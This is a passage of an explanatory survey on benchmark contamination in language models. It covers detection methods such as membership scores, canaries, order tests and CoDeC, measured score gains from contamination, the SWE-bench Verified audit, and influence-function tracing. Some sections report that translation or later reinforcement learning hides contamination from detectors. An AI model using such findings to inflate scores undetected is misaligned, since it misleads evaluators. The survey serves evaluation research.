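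Both scores work poorly on pre-training data. Braun summarises 2024 tests by Duan and colleagues, who ran Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters on documents from the Pile's training and held-out portions. The scores distinguished the two barely better than chance. Duan and colleagues attributed this to the size of the corpus, which a model typically trains on only about once, and to the many near-duplicates, which make seen and unseen text harder to tell apart. Text also varies in how predictable it is, so an unseen legal disclaimer can easily have a lower loss than a poem from the training data.

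Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but many of them compared old texts from the corpus with texts written after training ended. Das and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could tell such sets apart without using the model at all, because newer texts have newer topics. The membership tests in those studies may also have been detecting the difference in topics. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests also often flagged unseen samples that closely resembled training samples, so an accused developer could reasonably challenge the result in court.

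Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better scores won't fix this. To prove that a model trained on a text, the accuser has to show that the score would rarely be so high if the model had not. Training the model again without the text would test this directly, but that is too expensive even for someone who has the rest of the corpus. The alternative is to see how the model scores similar texts that it has definitely not seen, which are hard to find. For an article from 2019, articles published after the model's release are certainly unseen but differ in other ways, while other 2019 articles are similar enough but may have been in the corpus too. I think the main difficulty is getting texts that are similar enough, and for most old tests nobody has a suitable set.

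Test creators can get around the problem by making a random choice in advance. Suppose a creator draws one number from a list of 1,000 random 20-digit numbers and prints it in the test's file. A model that never saw the file has only a one in 1,000 chance of giving that number a higher probability than all 999 unused ones. A string planted this way is called a canary. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries, watermarked data and extraction as sound forms of proof. Canaries and watermarks don't help with tests that were released without them.

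### Looking for a whole test

A test has hundreds or thousands of questions, so signs of training that are faint in each one can become detectable together. The most rigorous method of this kind, from Oren and colleagues, relies on the order of the questions, as Braun explains. Many tests list their questions in an arbitrary order. If a model trained on the file, it may give that order a higher probability than other orders, whereas there is no reason to expect this from a model that has never seen the file.

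The tester computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and then in, say, 99 random orders. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, the lowest value possible with that many shuffles. If four shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, p is 5/100. The shuffles replace the unused random numbers as the comparison, so the tester needs no other unseen text. Someone who checks 100 clean combinations of model and test should expect about one p-value of 1/100 by chance.

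The calculation is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions run from easy to hard, or one question refers to the one before, a good language model may assign the published order a higher probability without having seen it. The method also fails to detect contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the corpus contained paraphrases or single questions scattered over different web pages. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the questions.

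*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), a method that doesn't depend on order. Examples in a prompt usually help a model predict more text of the same kind, but if the model has already trained on the dataset, they add little and may disturb what it memorised. The tester computes the average log-probability of a question's tokens, first on its own and then with another question from the same test in front of it. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions for which the average falls when the other question is added.

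On models with known corpora, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for loss and 0.785 for Min-K%. Zawalski and colleagues suggest treating CoDeC scores above 80 per cent as a warning sign. They also suggest comparing several models on the same test, because a very varied dataset can score up to 60 per cent on a model that has never seen it.

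The CoDeC paper also says that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test was in the corpus. Fine-tuning a model on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, produced a high score on other MMLU questions that the model had not seen. CoDeC seems to measure how familiar a model is with a kind of text, which can be useful, but it can't distinguish a model that has memorised the answers from one that has practised on similar questions.

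### How often the detectors are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other detectors on 25 models. One of the others, dataset inference, combines several membership scores and checks whether they are higher on the suspect data than on comparable unseen data. For testers who have no such unseen data, post-hoc dataset inference compares the suspect text with imitations written by another language model.

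One experiment tested the detectors on four sizes of Pythia, using 2,000 documents from the training portion and 2,000 from the held-out portion of each of four parts of the Pile. This gave 16 cases in which a detector should identify the documents as training data and 16 in which it should not.

| Detector | Alarms on training data | Alarms on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
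| Post-hoc dataset inference | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

CoDeC gave a positive result every time, as expected, because it measures familiarity and the held-out documents came from the same sources as the training data. Post-hoc dataset inference got only 12 of 32 cases right, worse than chance, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a model to produce convincing imitations. It got 23 right when the imitations came from a model trained on nearly all of the data.

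Dataset inference did well here because the Pile supplies comparable unseen text, which ordinary tests often don't. Zarzecki and colleagues also tried it on OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on the practice questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but not on those of MMLU or the reading test DROP. When they used each test's official exam questions as the unseen text, dataset inference flagged the practice questions of all three tests as training data, at all three model sizes. The false positives on MMLU and DROP may be due to differences in style or difficulty between the practice and exam questions.

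Across all the experiments, 201 of 335 results (60 per cent) were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures. That percentage depends on the mix of tests and isn't the accuracy of any one detector. Zarzecki and colleagues also used default settings throughout. Still, the false alarms on OLMo 2 are a good reason not to accuse a developer based on one detector.

Access to a model's internal activations has not solved the problem so far. Braun trained simple classifiers on the activations of Pythia models and of models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose, and found no clear sign of contamination in either group. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty in his correction for differences between the texts.

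Closed models are harder to study because their developers rarely show customers token probabilities. Lau and colleagues adapted the idea behind CoDeC to work without those probabilities. They ask the model for the next token at chosen points in a document, first without added context and then with extracts from three similar documents in front. They count how often the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one, and how often they do the reverse. In a patent text that Pythia had trained on, the extracts helped at 2 points and hurt at 11. In a patent text from 2025, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1.

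Only about a tenth of the points change, so Lau and colleagues save money by choosing points where the document and the extracts share wording. With 100 documents, 16 points in each and two questions per point, an audit takes at most 3,200 calls to the model. On the 11 base models with known corpora, the method reached an AUC of 0.952, about the same as CoDeC. But the unseen documents were all newer than the models, so some of this score may reflect the documents' age.

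The audit mostly failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1 per cent of the points. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models gave usable answers, but datasets they had very probably seen scored about the same as texts from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new texts on any of the five models. This doesn't rule out training on MMLU, because the extracts can change almost nothing when a model already predicts nearly every MMLU token correctly.

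Post-training could in principle erase the signs that these methods rely on. Lau and colleagues checked five open models before and after supervised fine-tuning, in some cases followed by training on human preferences. The AUC stayed the same or rose slightly for four of them and fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. None of these models had gone through the long reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that even brief training of this kind can hide contamination that was detectable after supervised fine-tuning. A tester who can get the base checkpoint should therefore audit it as well as the finished model, although the base checkpoint can't show whether the developer trained on the test later.

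## How much does having seen a test raise the score?

Detecting a test in a model's training data doesn't show how much the test raised the model's score. To measure that, researchers deliberately add tests to training data and compare the resulting model's scores with those of a model trained without them. The gain ranges from nothing to almost the whole score.

### Degrees of exposure

The question "A cinema has 36 rows of 47 seats. How many people can sit down?" or one like it could have appeared in a model's training data in several forms.

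| Degree of exposure | What the training text might contain |
|---|---|
| Identical text | The question and its answer, copied from the test |
| Paraphrase | "There are 36 rows in a cinema, each with 47 seats. What is the largest audience it can hold?" |
| Translation | The same question in Arabic |
| Same problem in other words | A farmer who plants 36 lines of 47 trees and counts them |
| Same task format | Thousands of other short word problems with numerical answers |

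The last of these is practice rather than contamination, but it can also raise a score.

### Searching for shared words

With *n* set to five words, an n-gram search breaks the 14 words of the cinema question into ten overlapping runs, such as "a cinema has 36 rows" and "cinema has 36 rows of". A copy of the question in the corpus matches all ten, but the paraphrase in the table matches none, because the longest runs it shares with the original are two words long, such as "47 seats".

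Some developers use the search to delete text before training, and others use it afterwards to estimate how much contamination helped. *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes two small models, takes the second approach with runs of 13 and 20 tokens. It counts a question as clean if less than 20 per cent of it overlaps with the corpus, and then computes

Z = (average score on the group − expected average) / standard deviation

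for each group of questions. The expected average and standard deviation are those of a random group of the same size. The larger model did suspiciously well on overlapping questions from the reading test DROP when the runs were 13 tokens long, but not when they were 20. Questions that appear on the web may also be easier than others, which would raise Z without any memorisation. Paraphrased questions, meanwhile, end up in the clean group and make the difference look smaller.

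In their 2023 paper *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on reworded questions from MMLU. The model scored about 86 per cent on MMLU, roughly level with GPT-4. An n-gram search, which looks for matching sequences of words, did not flag the reworded questions.

### Searching for shared meaning

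In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, their name for the texts that cause soft contamination. They searched all of the post-training data and a random 1 per cent of the pre-training data, 260 gigabytes in total.

Researchers used a model to turn each text and test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. For two programming tests, they took 100 texts per question from the most similar 0.1 per cent of each dataset and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each text was a duplicate of the question. Gemini found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the questions from Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

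The judge's mistakes could inflate these percentages. When the researchers checked it against their own labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, 100 checks per question would produce at least one false duplicate for almost every question, so the headline figures rely heavily on Gemini 3 Pro's second check of the flagged pairs. Two other results are harder to explain by error. About 40 per cent of the most similar texts for MBPP were duplicates, and the single closest text was a duplicate for 28 per cent of the Codeforces questions.

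Spiesberger and colleagues also define duplicates broadly, counting any training text that poses a more general problem or supplies the key idea. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained another function that does this, as any large collection of code would. The 100 per cent figure for MBPP therefore partly reflects how common its exercises are.

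Standard filters removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5 per cent of those for Codeforces, and all the filters together removed 11 per cent for Codeforces and 0.6 per cent for MBPP. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data. The OLMo team has since fixed this.

### Learning the answers or learning the test

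To see how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3's chat model on half of a test, using either the original questions or semantic duplicates, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and, as a control, on a related test. For MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, the control was a set of detective puzzles. For MBPP, a set of Python exercises, the control was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises.

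| Test and training | Half used in training | Other half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, original questions | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, original questions | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR the model gained about 20 points on questions it had never seen, so it can't simply have recalled their answers. It had learned how to do MuSR questions, probably with help from Claude's solutions. The paper calls this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain reaches new questions from the same test but not related tests. The evidence that it doesn't reach related tests is weak, since OLMo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles both before and after.

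The results on MBPP were different. Training on the original questions mainly raised scores on those same questions, as we would expect from memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves of MBPP and on HumanEval, which looks more like learning to program. On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates barely helped and sometimes lowered scores.

Another experiment used base models and fewer duplicates. The researchers mixed 500 duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of 125 questions, into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes, OLMo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of the questions than versions trained without duplicates. The paper describes four duplicates of a question per 10,000 examples as a natural rate, but that figure comes from MBPP's common Python exercises, and the search had found no duplicates of MuSR.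 For OLMo 3, part of the gap also arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training.

### Adding copies during pre-training

In pre-training, a test question appears among billions of other sentences, and the model has a long time to forget it. Fine-tuning doesn't reproduce these conditions well, so several researchers have put tests into the pre-training text itself.

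Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text and up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score, but it rose sharply at around 100 copies and approached 100 per cent with the most copies.

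Those 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of the largest model's training text. The same share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be about 145,000 copies, which is hard to imagine happening by accident. But larger models may need less contamination to gain as much. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They removed the tenth of a translation test's examples that already overlapped with the corpus, then added 1, 10 or 100 copies of the rest. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Contamination raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller one's by up to about 9. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much.

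Good translations are also useful training material, so some of that gain could have been real improvement. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the following year's test, which they had kept out of the training text. Gains were up to 26 points larger on the contaminated test than on the new one, so most of the largest gains did not carry over.

The model had to see both the original sentence and its translation to benefit much. Either one alone had small and inconsistent effects. Putting the two in separate documents raised the score less than presenting them as a pair in the format of the test. The model also needed some knowledge of the language. The rest of the corpus was not meant to include Yoruba, and after seeing 100 copies of test sentences in that language, the larger model scored 1.3 on them, compared with 1.4 for the clean model.

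Scores on multiple-choice tests also rise more when the training data contains more copies of the questions. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, with a contamination experiment as one of ten experiments in the same run. Including four copies of a question with its correct answer raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and including 144 copies raised it by 19. The effect grew with model size across four models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

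Running ten experiments together saves money, but one could distort the results of another. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interference. The experiments changed only 1.8 per cent of the training text. The model trained with all ten experiments scored 55.2 per cent on 10,000 questions that were not part of them, close to the ordinary OLMo 2 model's 55.5 per cent.

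A single copy can leave a trace even when the score doesn't move. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to their models' loss on the MATH solutions:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training, and E is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power. For models trained without the test, the estimated floor was 3.59. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a loss below that. If that estimate is right, training on one copy lowered the loss more than any amount of training without the test could. But the estimate is extrapolated from five small models, and a lower loss did not yet mean correct answers.

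### How later training changes the effect

The size of the effect depends on when the model saw the test, because models forget much of what they have seen. In one run, Kocyigit and colleagues inserted 100 copies of the German–English test early in the larger model's training. Its score jumped by about 70 points, but only about 40 points of that gain remained after another 100,000 training steps. Copies inserted later produced a smaller jump but a larger effect at the end of training. Copies spread evenly through training had the largest final effect. This is also the most realistic case, because developers shuffle their data.

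Training on more new text also weakens the effect of having seen the test. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models on up to 16 times as much new text, the heavily contaminated ones got worse at predicting the MATH solutions, while the others improved. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems reduced the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, and increased it for those that had seen more. They suspect that the fine-tuning overwrote memorised solutions. A score that falls after relevant practice may therefore be a sign of contamination, at least in models this small.

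Contamination during fine-tuning has less time to fade than contamination during pre-training. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on three copies of six tests along with 10,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent after training on 15,000 clean examples. Three copies in fine-tuning added about 11 points, whereas four copies in Bordt and Pawelczyk's pre-training run added one. The models and tests differ, so timing may not explain the whole gap. A third version of the Qwen model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 per cent, so a contaminated model can score below one trained on more clean examples.

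### Long answers are harder to recite

To recite a memorised solution, a model has to get every token right. If it samples each correct token with 99 per cent probability, it completes a 100-token solution 37 per cent of the time and a 400-token solution only 2 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it reproduces the whole solution as long as the memorised token is the most likely one at each step.

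Schaeffer and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. For the largest model trained on 316 copies of the test, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens.

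Recitation can also get easier as it goes along, because the text so far reminds the model of the rest. In most of their models, the average loss at token *t* roughly followed

loss at token t = E + A × t^(−α)

and the chance of reciting the whole solution is *e* raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, every extra token carries a lasting risk, and long solutions soon become hopeless. If E is close to zero, the result depends on α. With A = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the chance of completing even a 100-token solution is less than one in 10,000. With α = 2, the losses shrink so quickly that the chance never falls below about 44 per cent, however long the solution is. The paper calls this last case "deterministic lock-in" and finds it in heavily contaminated models.

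The paper calls high temperature a "truth serum" because it removes most of the gain from memorisation. But the added randomness can also cause mistakes when a model is working out the answer rather than recalling it. The clean models in this study could solve almost no MATH problems, so the experiment can't show how much high temperature would lower a score that came from real skill.

### When the wording changes

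In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, rewording the test problems or changing only their numbers removed the whole benefit of having trained on them. The 344-million-parameter model solved at most 0.04 per cent of the altered problems, even after training on 3,162 copies of the originals. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that training on paraphrases raised scores on the originals. The results probably differ because Yang's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was already capable enough to connect two versions of the same question, while Schaeffer's small models could use little except the exact sequence of tokens.

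Larger models show a similar result when the test questions are translated. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on Arabic versions of MMLU's test questions, then tested the models in English. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7 to 69.0 per cent, and the other three gained 3 to 10 points. A version of the Min-K% score did no better than chance at identifying the questions the models had seen. The study had no comparison group trained on Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the gain may have come from practice. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, two models improved steadily as contamination increased, but Mistral's score collapsed at the highest level.

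In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) tried to separate recall from practice completely. He built 2,048 programming tasks, each with a random-looking key and four possible values. A private list determined which value was correct, and nothing in the task revealed the answer, so a model that had not seen the list should score 25 per cent. For each type of task, he fine-tuned two copies of a model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. For every task, only one of the two copies had therefore seen the answer.

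Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gains were almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after he renamed the data fields. But every version kept the same key, which the models could still use to look up the answer. An ordinary paraphrased question has no such key. The experiment is therefore good evidence that memorised facts can raise a score, but weaker evidence about whether models recognise a reworded question.

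### Practice without the questions

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still include many similar ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue that this distorts comparisons between models. Newer base models did better on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school maths test, than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same relevant practice questions, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

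This suggests that the newer models' lead came mostly from practice with the kind of task, some of it perhaps during mid-training. Such practice can teach useful skills, so the higher scores were not necessarily false. But the result undermines the claim that newer models got more general ability out of the same computing power. Giving every model the same practice makes the comparison fairer, but the comparison then measures how well each model learns the task rather than what it could already do.

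### Tests the model cannot have seen

The most direct check is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new school maths problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The models whose scores dropped still solved many of the new problems. On tests of this size, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two scores by about two points, so a drop of eight points is clear evidence of a real gap, but a drop of three is not.

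A real gap between scores on the old and new questions can have causes other than memorisation. The new questions may be slightly harder, or a model may have learned habits that suit the style of the old ones. Researchers can check whether the new questions are harder by testing models that finished training before the old test came out, because those models cannot have memorised either set. If they also score lower on the new questions, the new questions are probably harder.

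Training on a test can also raise scores on questions the model has not seen, so the absence of a drop does not rule out contamination. OLMo 3 scored 87.9 per cent on the half of MuSR it had trained on and 87.3 per cent on the other half, but training on the first half had raised both scores by more than 20 points. A tester who used the second half as a fresh test would see no sign of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend using a different test of the same skill, which might reveal this effect of practice, provided that the model scores well above chance on it. Even then, the two tests may overlap. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised scores on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

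Many testers now replace questions regularly. LiveBench adds recent ones, and LiveCodeBench collects new programming problems as contest sites publish them. Others change the names and numbers in an old test, which takes less work. Researchers have done this with MATH-500 to check whether Qwen models had memorised it.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified shows how exposure and badly designed tasks can together make a score meaningless. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

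OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. Others checked for features that weren't in the description.

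That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the set. If a model without inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. Near that limit, remembering the original fix may matter more than programming skill, because it can give the model a name that it could not work out through skill.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some fixes or task descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

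These examples show that the models had learned from at least some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added. Because the projects' code and release notes are public, a model could have learned a fix without seeing the benchmark itself. Researchers also can't tell from the finished models whether they saw this material in pre-training or later.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were also broken, which makes failure on those tasks weak evidence of whether a model can program.

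## Can an ability be traced to the documents that taught it?

Researchers can add a test to a model's training text to measure how this affects its score on that test. To explain an ability that a model already has, they have to work backwards from its answers to the documents that influenced them. If a model can multiply, for example, they would like to know whether it learned from printed times tables, explanations of long multiplication or millions of shop receipts.

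Researchers need the training corpus to trace an ability to the documents that taught it, so they either study open models such as OLMo or work with the company that built the model. Outsiders can search the web for pages that support a closed model's answer, but those pages may not have been in the corpus. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) adds that the real source may be proprietary text, which a web search can't find.

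Findings about particular documents don't transfer to closed models, but broad patterns might. Developers use much of the same web text, so a number that is common in an open corpus is probably common in a hidden one too. If several open models learn arithmetic mainly from worked examples, a closed model probably does as well. This argument from analogy gets weaker the more synthetic or purchased text the developer uses.

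### Counting

The simplest approach is to count how often a term appears in the corpus and compare the count with the model's accuracy on questions that contain it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi and colleagues did this for numbers in the Pile. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which appears less often. On some tasks, accuracy on the most common tenth of terms was over 70 points higher than on the rarest tenth.

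In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For a question about where Marie Curie was born, for example, they would count the documents that mention both Curie and Warsaw. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25 per cent of questions that had around ten such documents in its corpus, and over 55 per cent of those that had around 10,000.

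These are correlations, and frequency may not be the cause. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which also makes them easier to calculate with. Famous people appear in more documents, but test writers may also ask easier questions about them. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions and training a new 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, which is good evidence that the documents had taught the model those facts.

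The arithmetic study had no such check. Even if frequency causes the difference in accuracy between 23 and 24, the model might still have a general method that it applies less reliably to unfamiliar numbers. People who can do long multiplication also make more mistakes with 23 than with 10.

Counting can also reveal an unexpected source. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, could translate although its developers had not deliberately included translation examples in its training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster found that about 1.4 per cent of its training sequences were bilingual. They also found that 0.34 per cent contained a sentence together with its translation, which amounted to over 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages.

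Languages with more translation pairs also had more ordinary text, so counting alone couldn't separate their effects. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, though less so for the larger model, which may have been better at connecting languages that appeared only separately in its training data. The experiment shows that training on the pairs can teach translation, but nobody retrained the full PaLM, so it's unclear how much of PaLM's ability came from them.

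Knowing the source of the skill also helped researchers elicit it. Web pages often label a translation in its own language, with "Français:" rather than "French:". Using such labels in prompts improved PaLM's translations out of English, so the poorer results with English labels were partly due to the prompt rather than a lack of ability.

### Searching

Researchers can also search the corpus for the words in a model's answer. Infini-gram, a search engine that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, makes this fast enough for trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all the places where "47 × 36" occurs are next to each other. The software finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list. For a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, this takes only about 42 halvings.

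*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds the longest runs of words in an OLMo answer that also occur in the model's training data. It keeps the long and unusual runs and shows the user the documents they appear in, usually within seconds. Its developers warn users not to treat these documents as the cause of the answer.

Suppose OLMo writes "47 × 36 = 1,692" and a search of its training data finds the same line in a worksheet. The model may have memorised the worksheet, or it may have calculated the answer. Most products of two-digit numbers probably appear somewhere in several trillion tokens, so a tester should expect a match in either case. The model may also have learned the answer from differently worded text, which the search would miss.

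A search that finds no match can be more useful than one that does. A tester could search OLMo's training corpus for five-digit multiplications and choose ones that don't appear in any of the usual formats. If the model solves most of them, it can't have copied those answers. The search still wouldn't show which documents taught it the method.

*DataDignity* (2026) argues that many tests of source-finding tools are too easy because the answer and the right document share so many words. For a harder test, researchers trained models further on invented encyclopedia articles and asked questions about them, so they knew which article each answer should come from. A method that also used the model's internal activations beat the best of eleven text-search methods in 32 of 45 comparisons. The activations evidently contain clues to the source that the answer's wording lacks.

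### Estimating influence

The most ambitious methods try to estimate what would have happened if a document had not been in the corpus. Someone could find out by removing the document and training the model again, but doing this for billions of documents is hopeless. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. The method comes from statistics, and Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic scaled it up to large language models in 2023. The formula is

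influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and each factor has a job:

- L(x, θ) is the model's loss on document *x*. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which that loss would rise as each parameter increased. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the loss on the whole corpus, or how quickly the overall fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks changes that the rest of the corpus would strongly resist and allows larger changes elsewhere.
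- f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer that the researcher wants to explain. Its gradient, ∇f, gives the effect of each parameter on that answer.

Suppose a model has only one parameter. If ∇L is −3, increasing the parameter makes the document more likely, and if ∇f is 2, it makes the answer more likely too. With a curvature of 60, the influence is −2 × (1/60) × (−3) = 0.1. If the other documents constrain the parameter more tightly and the curvature is 600, the influence is only 0.01. A document that pushes the parameter down instead has a negative influence.

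For a model with 7 billion parameters, the curvature matrix H would have 49 quintillion entries. To simplify the calculation in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated H from 100,000 documents, treated the model's layers as independent and left out the parameters of its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would have taken about as much compute as pre-training, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

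Ruis and colleagues also took the documents' gradients from the base model but the answers' gradients from a fine-tuned version, and ignored what fine-tuning had changed. This could matter, since *DebugLM* (2026) cites earlier work in which attribution became unstable when training had several stages. To check their method, they removed the documents it ranked most influential from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. That supports the rankings for fine-tuning, but nobody has run the same check on a full pre-training corpus of this size.

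### Documents that teach a procedure

Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion, and had access to the company's private corpus. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger one's. For the maths problems, the researchers found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because lower-ranked documents contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems.

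The influential documents for the maths problems more often showed how to do the calculation. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope problem included code or maths that explained how to find a slope. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, as expected if the models had learned a method. This was mostly not the case for questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, although the shared layout of the worked steps explained some of the pattern.

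The models might still have relied on a few rare documents that contained the exact answers but were not among the 5 million sampled. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, and for small sums it is hard to see why a model would depend on rarer documents instead of the answers in the sample. But they chose problems that the models could solve at least 80 per cent of the time, so the result may not hold for harder reasoning. Individual rankings can also be wrong. For one maths problem, the top-ranked document had nothing to do with the question.

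### Sources of social reasoning in OLMo 3

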